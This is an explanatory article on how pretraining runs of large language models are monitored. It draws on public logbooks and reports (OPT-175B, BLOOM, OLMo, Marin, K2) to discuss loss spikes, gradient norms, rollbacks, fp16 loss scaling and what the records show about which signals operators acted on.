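# What public logbooks of large language model pretraining show about monitoring

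## What a pretraining run measures and how it fails

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a large language model. A neural network processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. After every batch of predictions, a program adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions slightly. This continues for weeks or months. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a run of nearly a month on 384 GPUs for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. The company Reflection used 6,144 GPUs for just under four weeks to train Beam, which has 501 billion weights, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

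During a run, the training program logs numbers about the run, called telemetry, and the engineers on duty usually keep notes. Most developers keep both private. A few have published them, including Meta for OPT-175B, the BigScience collaboration for BLOOM, the Allen Institute for AI for its OLMo models, and the open Marin project. These records can show which of the many logged numbers engineers acted on and which alarming jumps had a lasting cause that somebody had to remove, neither of which can be learned from the finished model.

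### One step, from batch to checkpoint

A pretraining run consists of many nearly identical steps, each of which starts with a batch of text. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that its largest model, with 375 billion weights, trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps. That is about 34 million tokens per step, or about 4,000 sequences of 8,192 tokens.

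For every position in the batch the network outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The loss is the average, over all N positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(correct token)

A lower loss is better. Late in the first phase of its training, the 375B model had a loss of about 0.88, which corresponds to a typical probability of 41% on the right token. A model that assigned equal probability to all 250,624 tokens in that vocabulary would have a loss of 12.4.

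The program then works backwards through the network and calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The gradient is the full list of these rates of change, and the gradient norm is its length as a vector. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the code computes the norm by treating all the parameters as one vector, squaring every entry of the gradient, adding the squares and taking the square root. Because this single number summarizes billions of entries, it can hide a problem in one layer, which is the main argument for also logging a separate norm for each layer.

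Before using the gradient, most programs clip it. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed this for an older kind of network whose gradients sometimes exploded. With a limit c, the rule is:

if ‖g‖ > c, replace g by g · c/‖g‖

When a gradient's norm exceeds the limit c, clipping scales the gradient down to length c without changing its direction. In the 375B run the limit was 1.0, and clipping took effect on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second. The logged norm is measured before clipping. A norm measured afterwards could never exceed 1.0, so it would not show the large gradients an operator wants to see.

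The clipped gradient goes to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Nearly every run discussed here uses some form of the one that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

mₜ = β₁·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)·gₜ

vₜ = β₂·vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)·gₜ²

Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so Adam divides them by a correction that fades as training goes on:

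m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ)  and  v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

The new weight is then

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε)

Here α is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, α = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

Dividing by √v̂ makes the step almost independent of the gradient's scale, and each weight moves by roughly α at most. If every gradient grows tenfold, m̂ and √v̂ both grow tenfold and the change cancels. Clipping therefore does little under Adam if it shrinks all gradients alike, but it matters when one batch produces a gradient far larger than the recent ones.

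The limit on the step is only approximate. With the default settings, a weight whose gradient has been zero until now can move by about 3.2α in one step. β₂ also sets how many past steps the average of squared gradients covers, which is roughly 1,000 at 0.999 and seven at 0.857, the value Reflection chose for Beam. Updates can jump when this average lags behind the current gradients, as happened in the Marin 32B run.

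The learning rate follows a schedule, climbing during a short warm-up and then either staying at its peak or decaying. Logging it takes no extra computation. Logging the norm of the weights takes little, and it can be useful. In *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier 70B model, the K2 Team noticed that the weight norm stopped changing once the learning rate fell below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. From this plot, rather than from the loss, the team suspected that learning had stalled at the limits of numerical precision, and it ended pretraining at a higher learning rate instead of letting the rate decay to zero.

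The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's whole state. Beam's checkpoints, saved every 250 steps, were 7.7 terabytes each, or about 15 bytes per weight, because they held Adam's averages as well as the weights. After a crash, engineers resume from the latest checkpoint. If they distrust it, they go back to an earlier one, which is called a rollback. When the K2 Team switched the 375B model to a new data mixture, it kept only the weights, discarding Adam's averages, and raised the learning rate from near zero again over 1,000 steps.

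### What the measurements cost

The loss and the gradient norm are by-products of the step. Throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, needs only a clock, and Hugging Face treated any lasting departure from 13,500–14,000 tokens per second as a red flag. (That must be a figure per GPU. At that speed in total, SmolLM3's 11 trillion tokens would have taken about 25 years.)

Monitoring takes more time when a team wants numbers for every layer. Reflection tracked activation statistics (the sizes of the values that layers pass on), gradient and weight norms per layer, and how evenly the model spread its work over its specialised sub-networks, the "experts". The data for each metric is split across thousands of GPUs, and the usual method combines it with a separate round of communication for each metric. With about 6,000 GPUs, this took around 15 seconds per step. Beam's token counts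 imply some 473,000 steps in under four weeks, or about five seconds per step, so measuring everything at every step this way would have roughly quadrupled the length of the run.

Reflection at first measured every 100 steps, which reduced the average overhead to 150 milliseconds per step but lost most of the temporal detail. It then wrote a system that packs many metrics into one exchange, which cut the overhead to about one second per measured step and made it practical to log every ten steps. Many loss spikes are still shorter than that interval. In the first phase of the 375B run, half of the spikes on the path to the final model lasted four steps or fewer, so the per-layer curves on a published dashboard can miss an event that the loss curve shows clearly.

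Validation loss applies the same formula as training loss to text that the developers keep out of training, so it needs a separate evaluation. Each training step already produces a training loss, but that loss can be misleadingly low if the model has seen the text before. In a run that reads everything once, every batch is new, and the two losses differ little apart from the choice of text. Few large runs now read all their data only once, and Beam read its code data 2.3 times on average. A team can also split the loss by source. During the training of IDEFICS-80B, a model for images and text, the operators plotted a separate curve for each of two datasets. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) reports that spikes sometimes appeared in both curves and sometimes in only one. A single averaged curve would have obscured that difference.

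Benchmarks, which are sets of test questions, take the most compute because the model has to work through whole tasks, so teams run them only on occasional checkpoints. They can reveal problems that don't show up in the loss. SmolLM3's loss curve looked fine for its first trillion tokens, and only a benchmark comparison with an older, smaller model revealed that something was wrong. Benchmarks can also give false alarms. During a later training stage of the 3.7B model in *K2-Horizon*, scores on MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics) fell by about 28 and 15 points with no loss spike. By the next checkpoint, both scores had risen above their earlier levels. Nobody has explained the dip, and a team that saw only the low scores might well have rolled back the run unnecessarily.

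### Why one reading means little

Each step uses different text, and some text is harder to predict, so the loss fluctuates even when nothing is wrong with the run. In the 375B run, the usual fluctuation was about 0.012 around a level of 0.89. Tokens come in documents, and a long stretch of code or garbage shifts the loss on thousands of them together. The batch therefore probably behaves more like a sample of a few thousand items than like 34 million independent draws, whose average would hardly move.

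Any definition of a spike therefore has to compare a value with its recent neighbours. *K2-V2* uses the score

z = (loss − m)/(1.4826 · MAD)

where m is the median over a trailing window of 1% of the run and MAD is the median distance of the losses from that running median. The factor makes the result comparable to a standard deviation. A value of z above 5 counts as a spike. Medians barely react to a few extreme values, which is their advantage over averages here.

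OLMo-core, the Allen Institute for AI's training library, includes a simpler rule. Its *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.stability_monitor* flags a loss or gradient norm more than six standard deviations above the mean of the last 128 values. One large spike inflates that standard deviation for the next 128 steps, during which a second spike must be more than about half as tall as the first to be flagged. Spike counts from different teams are comparable only if the teams define spikes the same way.

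Repeating a run with a different random seed also changes the result, even on validation text. In its small-scale experiments, Reflection ignored any difference in results equivalent to less than 5% in compute, because seed and sampling noise could produce it.

### Spikes and divergence

Bekman and Foreman sort loss spikes by what happens afterwards. In fast-recovering spikes, the loss returns to its old curve almost at once. A 13B test model that preceded BLOOM had many of these, some of them huge, but kept training. Slow-recovering spikes take much longer, and IDEFICS-80B had one. In the third group, the loss recovers only partly. One attempt at a 104B model, also before BLOOM, spiked, improved for a while and then diverged, meaning its loss rose for good. Other 104B attempts diverged without a spike, and each restart made a little progress before the loss rose again. An alarm triggered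 only by sudden jumps would be slow to catch these divergences.

Other teams sort spikes into two groups. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on the Ling model, separates narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. *ZClip* (2025) calls its two groups benign and malignant.

The 375B run had both kinds of spike. One raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, a jump about 15 times the normal jitter, and had no visible effect on later training. Another began at step 84,114 and raised the loss to 5.4. The loss stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still too high when that branch of the run ended, more than 400 steps after the spike began. Training resumed from step 82,001 and passed through the same steps without a similar spike.

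There is no way to know whether the loss would have come down by itself, because the team rolled the run back. Training logs in general have this weakness as evidence. Operators interrupt the worst spikes, so a log seldom shows whether a spike was malignant or just slow to recover. In the first phase of the 375B run, 184 of the 267 spike episodes were on branches that the team later discarded.

Spikes were hard to predict from the gradient norm. The K2 Team modelled the odds of a spike using the norm in the steps before it, and found no measurable signal 11 to 100 steps ahead. In the last ten steps, each standard deviation increase in the log gradient norm multiplied the odds by 1.8 to 1.9, but that increase in the norm may simply be the start of the spike.

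### What operators do about it

Teams often wait out a loss spike because rolling back wastes compute. *K2-V2* describes letting narrow spikes pass and rolling back only for wide ones. The monitor for the 375B run automated a similar choice. Every 30 minutes it checked the recent losses, and it triggered a rollback if ten consecutive steps were all above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2. The first condition filtered out isolated jumps, and the second filtered out losses that were only slightly high. The run also logged the gradient norm, but the monitor used only the training loss.

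Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint does not always get a run past a loss spike. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18, far worse than blind guessing, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked again within the next few steps. Rolling back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The run then resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to a slightly earlier one, at step 200,000, got it past the new spikes. If the replays used the same text in the same order, as replays normally do, the text alone cannot have caused the spikes, so the state of the weights and of Adam's averages must also have mattered.

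Results from the smaller models in *K2-Horizon* support the same conclusion. The 7B and 32B models were trained on identical batches at every step, but the 7B had 509 spike episodes and the 32B had 105.

Another common response to a spike is to skip the suspect data. *ZClip* reports that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, had more than 20 spikes, and that each time the team rewound the run and skipped several hundred batches. This worked, but the PaLM team never found the root cause, as Bekman and Foreman (2024) note in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*. The Ling team skipped the affected update and later mixed its data back in at random, which would make little sense if the data were simply bad. More direct evidence comes from experiments on small models in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), where avoiding the batches that set off spikes did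 not remove the model's tendency to spike.

Lowering the learning rate makes every update smaller. The Ling team lowered it automatically when a spike persisted. There is some evidence that this also prevents spikes. In the one K2-Horizon run with a steadily decaying rate, 91% of spikes occurred in the first 40% of training, compared with 43% to 67% in the runs with a constant rate. That run also trained the smallest model, so size could explain the difference, but the much larger K2-V2 had a decaying rate and the same early concentration of spikes.

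The last resort is to change the model itself. *Spike No More* (2023) traces spikes to gradients that grow too large inside the layers, and recommends small starting weights and larger input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* compared five pairs of runs that differed only in whether the layers that rescale activations had adjustable multipliers. Adding the multipliers sharply reduced fast spikes, which is much stronger evidence of a cause than a single rescued run. Later models also use QK-norm to limit the scores inside attention and z-loss to limit those at the output. Teams generally settle such changes before launch, because a different architecture or different starting weights usually means restarting training from the beginning.

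## The public records and what counts as evidence that a signal was watched

Stas Bekman, an engineer who kept many of the BigScience collaboration's training notes, also compiled a list of published logbooks. The February 2024 version, in ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), had six entries: BigScience's 104B experiments, BLOOM, OPT-175B, GLM-130B, IDEFICS-80B and an appendix to the BloombergGPT paper. Bekman asked readers to report any that were missing. Since then, developers have mostly published other kinds of records, mainly live dashboards and accounts written after the run.

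### Kinds of record

Meta released the OPT-175B logbook in May 2022 together with the model. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) says that publishing the notes would make it easier for other researchers to build on the work and would disclose how much computing and human effort an unstable run requires. Engineers on call wrote the 114 pages between November 2021 and January 2022. Such notes are the best evidence of what people were looking at because they were written before the engineers knew how the run would end.

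The dates of such notes are easier to check in some repositories than in others. Ecosyste.ms' *bigscience*, an index page for the collaboration's repository, lists 1,100 saved changes (commits), enough that a reader can usually find out when an entry appeared. Bekman made 680 of them, so one person's view probably dominates the notes. Hugging Face's *M4 Training Experiments Logbook and Knowledge Memos*, which covers IDEFICS-80B, has only four commits in its public history, so a reader has to rely on the notes themselves for the dates of individual entries. Hugging Face wrote the logbook mainly for its own staff, who might need to return to an old experiment 6–12 months later.

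Even good notes are a summary. In a code change of May 18, 2022, Bekman, under the account name stas00 (2022), pointed to two descriptions of a hang during BLOOM's training. The full discussion was on Hugging Face's Slack, which outsiders cannot read, and the summary was in the public chronicle.

Raw streams have the opposite strengths. Each line of BLOOM's log has thirteen fields, including the loss, gradient norm, learning rate, batch size, time per step and number of skipped steps, according to the run's readme, BigScience's *tr11 176B ML*. A script copied the log to a public page every hour. A bot uploaded the curves to BigScience's *tr11-176B-logs* (2022) for TensorBoard, a program that plots training metrics. The upload history is sixty pages long, and every visible entry is labeled "new data".

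For OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) used Weights & Biases, a commercial dashboard service. AI2's *OLMo* repository links the dashboards of the 1B, 7B and 13B models to their settings, their training data and checkpoints saved at least every 1,000 steps. An outsider can therefore measure things that AI2 never logged, which isn't possible by reading the OPT-175B records. But the repository has no diary of decisions.

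The Marin project publishes retrospectives and links them to the discussion threads and dashboards of each phase. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* does the same for smaller experiments, often with a one-line conclusion. Papers usually give the least detail. Google's account of PaLM gives the number of spikes and the remedy, and a few recent reports state only that a run had no spikes, which means little without a definition of a spike. The K2 Team's report on its 375B model is much better than most because it also counts spikes on branches the team discarded.

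| Run | Date | Size | Public | Missing or weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience 13B | 2021 | 13B | Chronicle, raw logs, curves | Gradient norms early in the run |
| BigScience 104B | 2021 | 104B | Chronicle, logs of failed attempts | A finished model |
| OPT-175B | Nov 2021–Jan 2022 | 175B | Logbook, training code | Open download of the largest model |
| BLOOM | Mar–Jul 2022 | 176B | Chronicle, hourly logs, curves, weights | Slack discussions |
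| GLM-130B | 2022 | 130B | Logbook in English and Chinese, logs, code, weights | Upkeep after July 2023 |
| IDEFICS-80B | 2023 | 80B | Chronicle, learning log, incident files | A history that dates the entries |
| BloombergGPT | 2023 | 50B | Appendix to the paper | Weights and raw logs |
| OLMo 2 | 2024–25 | 1B–32B | Dashboards, settings, data, checkpoints | Operators' daily notes |
| Marin 8B | 2024–25 | 8B | Retrospective, threads, dashboards | Detailed norms until a late rerun |
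| Marin 32B | 2025 | 32B | Retrospective, threads, report on the spikes | Notes left unedited since the events |
| Marin 535B | Aug–Nov 2026 | 535B | Run tracker, live dashboard, predicted loss | A retrospective, when the run ended |

The older records have mostly stayed online without much maintenance. In March 2025 Ecosyste.ms still listed the GLM-130B repository as open, with its last change in July 2023. AI2 has marked the OLMo repository as inactive and directs readers to its newer one. Bekman's list includes backup copies for every entry except the BloombergGPT paper.

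The largest recent addition is Marin's 535B model, which uses 23 billion of its weights for each token. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, described the run about two weeks after it started and linked a run tracker, a dashboard and a predicted loss. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it the largest open and live training run in history and gives December 1 as the expected end. The run finished on November 5. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, plots the loss at every logged step, about 390,000 steps if every step used 46.1 million tokens, and marks the five points where the team changed the data, the context length or how it spread work across machines. Without those marks, a deliberate change can look like an anomaly.

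Other new records are less useful here. According to *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026), the records for Marin's 67B model, Snowball, are on GitHub and Discord, and a full report is due in November. Discord is a chat server, which makes it a poor archive. Hugging Face has begun to stream training runs live, but *Live training streams bring public debugging to open RL* (O’Shei, 2026) reports only reinforcement learning experiments so far, not pretraining.

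In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) separates developers that release only weights, such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, from those that also release data and code, such as AI2, Hugging Face and Marin. The recent logbooks and dashboards come almost entirely from the second group. Meta, which is in the first group, published a full logbook once and then stopped.

### Logged, watched, acted on

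A field in a log file proves that a program recorded a number, but not that anybody read it or that the number was right. When the loss of BigScience's 13B model jumped from about 2.8 to 8.7, the gradient norm in the log stayed at 0.000 throughout. A model that is learning cannot have a gradient of zero, so the field was broken or empty, and it was not a signal available to the operators.

Showing that somebody watched a signal requires a dated note that mentions it or an alarm that depends on it. An alarm is evidence only for the condition it tests. BLOOM had an hourly "pulse" script, but the readme describes it as checking whether the training job was running or waiting in the queue, so it would not have alerted anyone if the loss diverged. The readme also has a reminder to update the script, because the team now had the machines to itself and a waiting job had become a fault. Alarms of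 this kind show what the team intended to watch, and sometimes the team watched slightly less than that.

After Percy Liang, who leads Marin, posted the loss curve of the project's 32B run in spring 2025, outsiders as well as operators were clearly watching its spikes. Marin received a lot of advice, and some people said the run was doomed. The team decided that spikes were acceptable as long as the loss recovered quickly.

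A signal counts as acted on if the record connects a reading to a decision. BLOOM's readme has a clear example about throughput, all on one page. BigScience planned to begin with 16 sequences per step and increase the number gradually. A log line showed 15.23 seconds per step at that size, from which the team calculated that reaching 384 sequences would take more than three days. It started with 192 instead, which raised the speed of each GPU from 8 to 73 trillion operations per second.

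The usual evidence that a loss or norm was watched is a rollback or a changed setting with a stated reason. In the 375B run, the automatic rollback system acted on the loss and only logged the gradient norm.

Some cases fall in between. BigScience's *misc-test-data* contains 132 megabytes of training text from around glitches in the 13B and 104B runs. Somebody noticed the glitches and extracted the text, which is strong evidence of watching. The files alone don't show that anyone changed the training as a result.

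This standard undercounts how often signals were watched, because an engineer who checks a dashboard and sees nothing odd leaves no record. A missing note is therefore weak evidence that nobody looked, especially for the loss, which practically everyone looks at.

### Four tests for a structural anomaly

A structural anomaly has a standing cause that brings the trouble back until somebody removes it. Four observations count in favour of one:

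1. The loss does not return to its earlier trend.
2. The anomaly recurs after a restart, or with different data.
3. It becomes more frequent, or the normal level of the signal drifts.
4. Removing a suspected cause ends it, where treating the symptom did not.

Whether the loss seems to have recovered from a spike depends on how long one waits. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* reports that BLOOM's only spike recovered in about 200 steps. A spike in the 13B run took about 500, and some in the 104B attempts took about 2,000. An operator with a limit of 1,000 steps would have called those 104B spikes permanent. A lasting change in the loss can also be very small. The spike that alarmed the team behind Marin's 32B run looked trivial next to the earlier ones, except that the loss settled at a slightly worse level afterwards.

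The trend itself needs a definition, and the run's own recent loss is a better basis for one than a forecast made before the run, provided that the data and learning rate stayed the same. Nobody can adjust a forecast afterwards, but forecasts are still too coarse for this purpose. Hall reports that an earlier Marin model with 129 billion weights landed within 1% of its predicted loss. An error of that size is about as large as the ordinary step-to-step jitter in the 375B run, so a small lasting shift could go unnoticed.

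An anomaly can also be a sign of a real problem even if the run recovers from it. In Marin's 32B run, every spike before the bad one recovered, and each would have looked like noise on its own. All the spikes stopped when the team changed the attention layers, so the earlier ones probably had the same cause as the bad one.

If a problem recurs after a restart, its cause survived the restart. The cause could still be any of several things, since a restart normally keeps the weights, the data order, the code and sometimes the same broken machine. Changing one of these at a time helps narrow down the cause. Marin rebuilt the optimizer's state for the 32B model but kept the weights. The gradients were stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned, so the team inferred that the problem was in the model. A restarted run therefore has to continue for a long time before anyone can call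 the restart a success, but many logbook entries end when the run is working again.

Growth in frequency is the weakest of the four, because small counts vary so much. Suppose that spikes occur independently at a constant rate, and that a run has 4 in one week and 9 in the next. The chance that at least 9 of the 13 fall in the second week is

P(X ≥ 9) = Σₖ₌₉¹³ C(13, k) / 2¹³ ≈ 0.13

so an apparent doubling would often happen by luck. With 4 and then 14, the chance falls to about 1.5%. Real spikes come in clusters, which makes even the second figure too impressive. A steady drift is easier to recognise. During a late phase of Marin's 8B run, the training loss rose slowly while the learning rate fell, which is the reverse of what should happen.

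That 8B run also shows why removing a cause is the most informative of the four. Marin's team first reset the optimizer's state and tried training without weight decay (a constant pull of the weights towards zero), but neither helped. According to Marin's retrospective, the team then reran the phase with many more norms logged and found that the output layer's weights were growing out of control. A small penalty on the model's output scores, the z-loss, stopped the rise. The team had measured the suspected cause before applying the fix, which most records don't show.

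A fix can work without showing what caused the problem. Marin's 32B run stopped spiking after the team added QK-norm, which limits the scores inside attention. Clipping, skipped updates and another optimizer had all failed. The team also warmed up the learning rate again at the same time, but the warm-up lasted only 1,000 steps and the spikes stayed away for the next 80,000, so it is an unlikely explanation. In its retrospective, however, the team notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-norm, and concludes that the right settings might have made it unnecessary. The run therefore supports the claim that adding QK-norm was enough to end the spikes in this model, but doesn't show that leaving it out was enough to cause them.

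Stronger proof would require putting the suspected cause back and seeing the spikes return. No team wants to do that to a run costing millions of dollars, so this evidence comes from small models.

### What the records leave out

Nearly every large run happened only once, so nobody knows how OPT-175B would have gone without a particular rollback. The second stage of OLMo 2 7B is a partial exception. AI2 ran it three times with the data in different orders, using 50 billion tokens each time, and the three dashboards show how much chance affects a short phase. There is no such comparison for the first stage, which used about 3.9 trillion tokens.

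When a run is in trouble, teams also change several things at once, which is sensible if the aim is a working model. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* names the fp16 number format and garbage in the data as the likely main obstacles for the 104B model. It attributes BLOOM's stability to bf16, cleaner data and an extra normalisation after the embedding layer. BLOOM's readme instead stresses that the 104B experiments could not get past the first few thousand steps until the team chose smaller starting weights. BLOOM had all four changes, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

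Marin's 8B retrospective has a smaller example. It attributes a brief spike to a change in the rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position, but says the team did not investigate. The batch size, learning rate and hardware had also changed at about the same time.

Accounts written in hindsight tend to be neater than those written at the time. The report that Marin opened on June 25, 2025 says "I dunno why" about the loss failing to settle after the bad spike. The later retrospective attributes the problem to the attention layers. That may well be right, but the team reached this explanation by finding out what worked. The two accounts also differ on how quickly the loss recovered after the change, with one giving 6.5 billion tokens and the other about 10 billion. The June report was last edited in October, so it isn't purely a record from the time either.

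A third version, Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), dates the persistent spikes to around step 70,000. According to the retrospective, the team had already tightened its gradient clipping because of spikes at step 56,400. Even careful accounts contain errors. The 8B retrospective, which warns of minor inaccuracies, describes the same batch size increase as 50% in one place and threefold in another. The threefold figure fits the token counts.

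The worst gap in the public record is failed runs that were never reported. BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* kept the raw curves of a failed experiment available for years, which is rare. The known failures, such as this one and a failed 70B run at AI2, come from organisations committed to openness. A company that abandons a model after three weeks has no paper in which to report it. The public record therefore probably underrepresents problems that end a run quickly and overrepresents those that a team managed to fix.

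The entries within a single logbook are also selective, because people write most when something goes wrong. Marin's retrospective says that unusually large gradient norms often preceded a loss spike. To judge how useful that warning was, one would also need to know how many large norms were not followed by a spike, and engineers don't write those down. The raw streams do contain them, and the K2 Team needed that kind of record to test the gradient norm as a warning.

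## Loss scale and activation norms in the OPT-175B run

After a divergence, Meta's engineers chose where to restart OPT-175B by looking at the loss scale and the activation norm of the model's last layer, in addition to the loss. The loss scale is a multiplier that training in the fp16 number format usually needs to keep small gradients from rounding to zero. It is also useful as an alarm, though it wasn't designed for monitoring.

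### How dynamic loss scaling works

fp16 has 16 bits for each number: one for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. NVIDIA's *Train With Mixed Precision* gives its largest value as 65,504 and its smallest value above zero as 2⁻²⁴, or about 5.96 × 10⁻⁸. The format saves memory and speeds up arithmetic, but many gradients are too small for it. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, found that about 5% of the weight gradients in a speech model were below the limit.

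Take a gradient of 10⁻⁸. This is less than half the smallest fp16 value, so it rounds to zero, and the weight it belongs to learns nothing from that batch. The remedy is to multiply the loss by a factor S before computing the gradients. By the chain rule, every gradient then grows by the same factor. With S = 65,536 (2¹⁶), the example becomes

10⁻⁸ × 65,536 ≈ 6.55 × 10⁻⁴

which fp16 stores at full precision. Afterwards the program converts the gradient to the 32-bit format fp32, which has room for much smaller numbers, and divides by 65,536 to get 10⁻⁸ back. It does this before clipping, so that the clipping limit keeps its usual meaning.

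S can also be too large. A gradient of 1.0 multiplied by 65,536 is just above fp16's maximum and turns into infinity, and an update that contained an infinity would ruin the weights for good. The largest safe factor is about 65,504 divided by the largest gradient. Since that gradient changes during training, most programs adjust S as they go. With the settings that NVIDIA reports using successfully, each step works like this:

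1. Multiply the loss by S and compute the gradients.
2. Check them for infinities and for NaN ("not a number", the result of an operation such as infinity minus infinity).
3. If there are any, skip the weight update, halve S and go on to the next batch.
4. If there are none, divide the gradients by S, clip them and update the weights.
5. After 2,000 steps in a row without an overflow, double S.

In a healthy run, this rule repeatedly doubles S, which causes an overflow, then halves it and doubles it again 2,000 steps later. It is therefore normal to skip one update about every 2,000 steps, or about 0.05% of updates.

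Networks vary widely in how much loss scaling they need. Narang and colleagues trained an object detection network that diverged without scaling but matched its fp32 accuracy with a factor of 8. In an NVIDIA example, the language model bigLSTM trained for a while without scaling and then diverged. In an example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), more than a third of the first layer's gradients still vanished with a factor of 65,536.

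### Why a collapsing scale is an alarm

Because S keeps returning to the highest value that doesn't overflow, it is a rough inverse measure of the largest gradient in the network:

S ≈ 65,504 / (largest gradient), to within a factor of two

If the gradients suddenly grow a thousandfold, S halves about ten times in ten steps. A quick series of halvings means that something in the network is growing very fast, though a single halving means little. Watching for this adds no computation, since the program has to check for overflow anyway. Facebook's *Source code for fairseq.optim.fp16_optimizer*, part of the library from which the OPT training code descends, needs only one comparison for that check, because a single infinite gradient makes the whole gradient norm infinite and the program has already calculated the norm for clipping.

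A plot of the gradient norm can omit the steps that overflow, because fairseq raises an error at those steps instead of returning the norm. Lightrun's *Conformer train has vanishing gradient and exploding gradient problems* includes a user's log that illustrates this, from a run unrelated to OPT. The last logged gradient norm was an unremarkable 0.173, but the loss scale had already fallen to 0.25. Soon afterwards the program reported infinities and NaNs, and training stopped because the scale had reached its minimum of 0.0001, which takes 30 halvings from 65,536.

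In that log, the first infinity appeared in the forward pass, which produces the predictions. Lowering S can't prevent this, because the program multiplies by S only after the forward pass. If activations exceed 65,504, every affected step overflows however small S is, and S falls to its minimum. So a collapsing scale has at least two possible causes, exploding gradients and activations too large for fp16, and an operator needs a second measurement to tell them apart.

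S falls faster than it recovers. At NVIDIA's settings, climbing from 1 back to 65,536 takes 16 doublings, or 32,000 steps. fairseq's default waiting time is much shorter on large clusters because it divides 16,384 by the number of GPUs. With 1,024 GPUs, the wait is 16 steps and the same climb takes 256. fairseq also doesn't halve S if overflows make up less than 5% of the steps since the last change. The curves of S from two runs can therefore look very different even if their gradients behave alike.

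The absolute value of S isn't comparable between programs either. If one program averages the loss over a sequence of 2,048 tokens and another sums it, the second has gradients 2,048 times as large and needs a scale 2,048 times smaller. A threshold chosen for one team's code may therefore be meaningless in another's.

### Divergence and the choice of restart points

Meta trained the model from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022, according to the reference page *OPT-175B*. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the cluster had 992 GPUs, each running at up to 147 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the 4.3 × 10²³ operations the model required would have taken 34 days without interruption, but the run lasted 63 calendar days. Hardware failures, which forced at least 35 manual restarts, and loss divergences each explain part of the difference.

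Susan Zhang, one of the model's developers, described the work in a December 2022 talk, and Teague (2022) published unofficial minutes of it in *Has It Trained Yet?*. Five engineers had about three months for the work and made about ten false starts in the first month. During run 11, the first attempt at full scale, the team noticed that instabilities coincided with the fp16 scale factor sometimes going to zero. The instabilities returned in run 12, "often preceded by divergence of loss scaling factor".

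Zhang and colleagues are more cautious in the paper about the order of events. They report a correlation between the loss diverging, the loss scale "crashing to 0", and a spike in the activation norm of the final layer, but not which came first or by how many steps. If the loss scale did usually fall first, it may have done so by only a few steps, as with the gradient norm in *K2-Horizon*, which gave almost no early warning of spikes.

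The falling scale probably didn't raise the loss directly. A step that overflows doesn't change the weights, so the loss can diverge only if other steps apply harmful updates. Large but finite updates may have pushed the weights into a bad region, where gradients and activations grew until they overflowed more and more often.

The activation norm measures this growth more directly. For each token, the last layer of OPT-175B outputs a vector of 12,288 values, and the activation norm is the magnitude of that vector. OPT-175B is a transformer, a type of network in which each layer adds its output to a running vector. If its 96 layers all begin to produce somewhat larger outputs, the increases combine in the final vector. Most transformers rescale this vector to a standard size before calculating predictions, so the norm can grow for a long time while the loss looks normal, which is the best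 argument for plotting the norm separately.

The norm is also loosely related to fp16's upper limit. A norm of about 65,504 would be enough to cause overflow if one value accounted for nearly all of it, but the norm could exceed seven million first if all the values were equal in magnitude, since each would be about 1/111 of the norm. A norm that keeps growing is therefore a bad sign at any level, but no particular level marks the point where overflow begins.

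When restarting the run, Zhang and colleagues looked for a checkpoint at which the loss scale was still "healthy" (at least 1.0) and after which the activation norms would trend downward "instead of growing unboundedly". They therefore acted on both signals, and the activation norms are a rare example of an internal statistic of the model guiding a decision during a run of this size.

The first condition, on the loss scale, is easy to check because fairseq saves the scale in every checkpoint. It matters in practice because fairseq also restores that scale on restart. A run that resumes with a scale of 1/1,024 loses every gradient below roughly 3 × 10⁻⁵ until the scale has climbed back, which is slow if the waiting time between increases is long. The paper does not give Meta's setting for the waiting time.

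The second condition is less simple because it concerns what happens after the checkpoint, and the paper's wording allows two readings. The engineers may have used the norms recorded in the failed attempt to pick a checkpoint from before the norms began to climb. They may also have restarted, watched the norms for a while, and tried an earlier checkpoint if the norms rose. In the second case, the norms served as a quick test of whether a restart would last, which might save days compared with waiting for the loss to diverge again.

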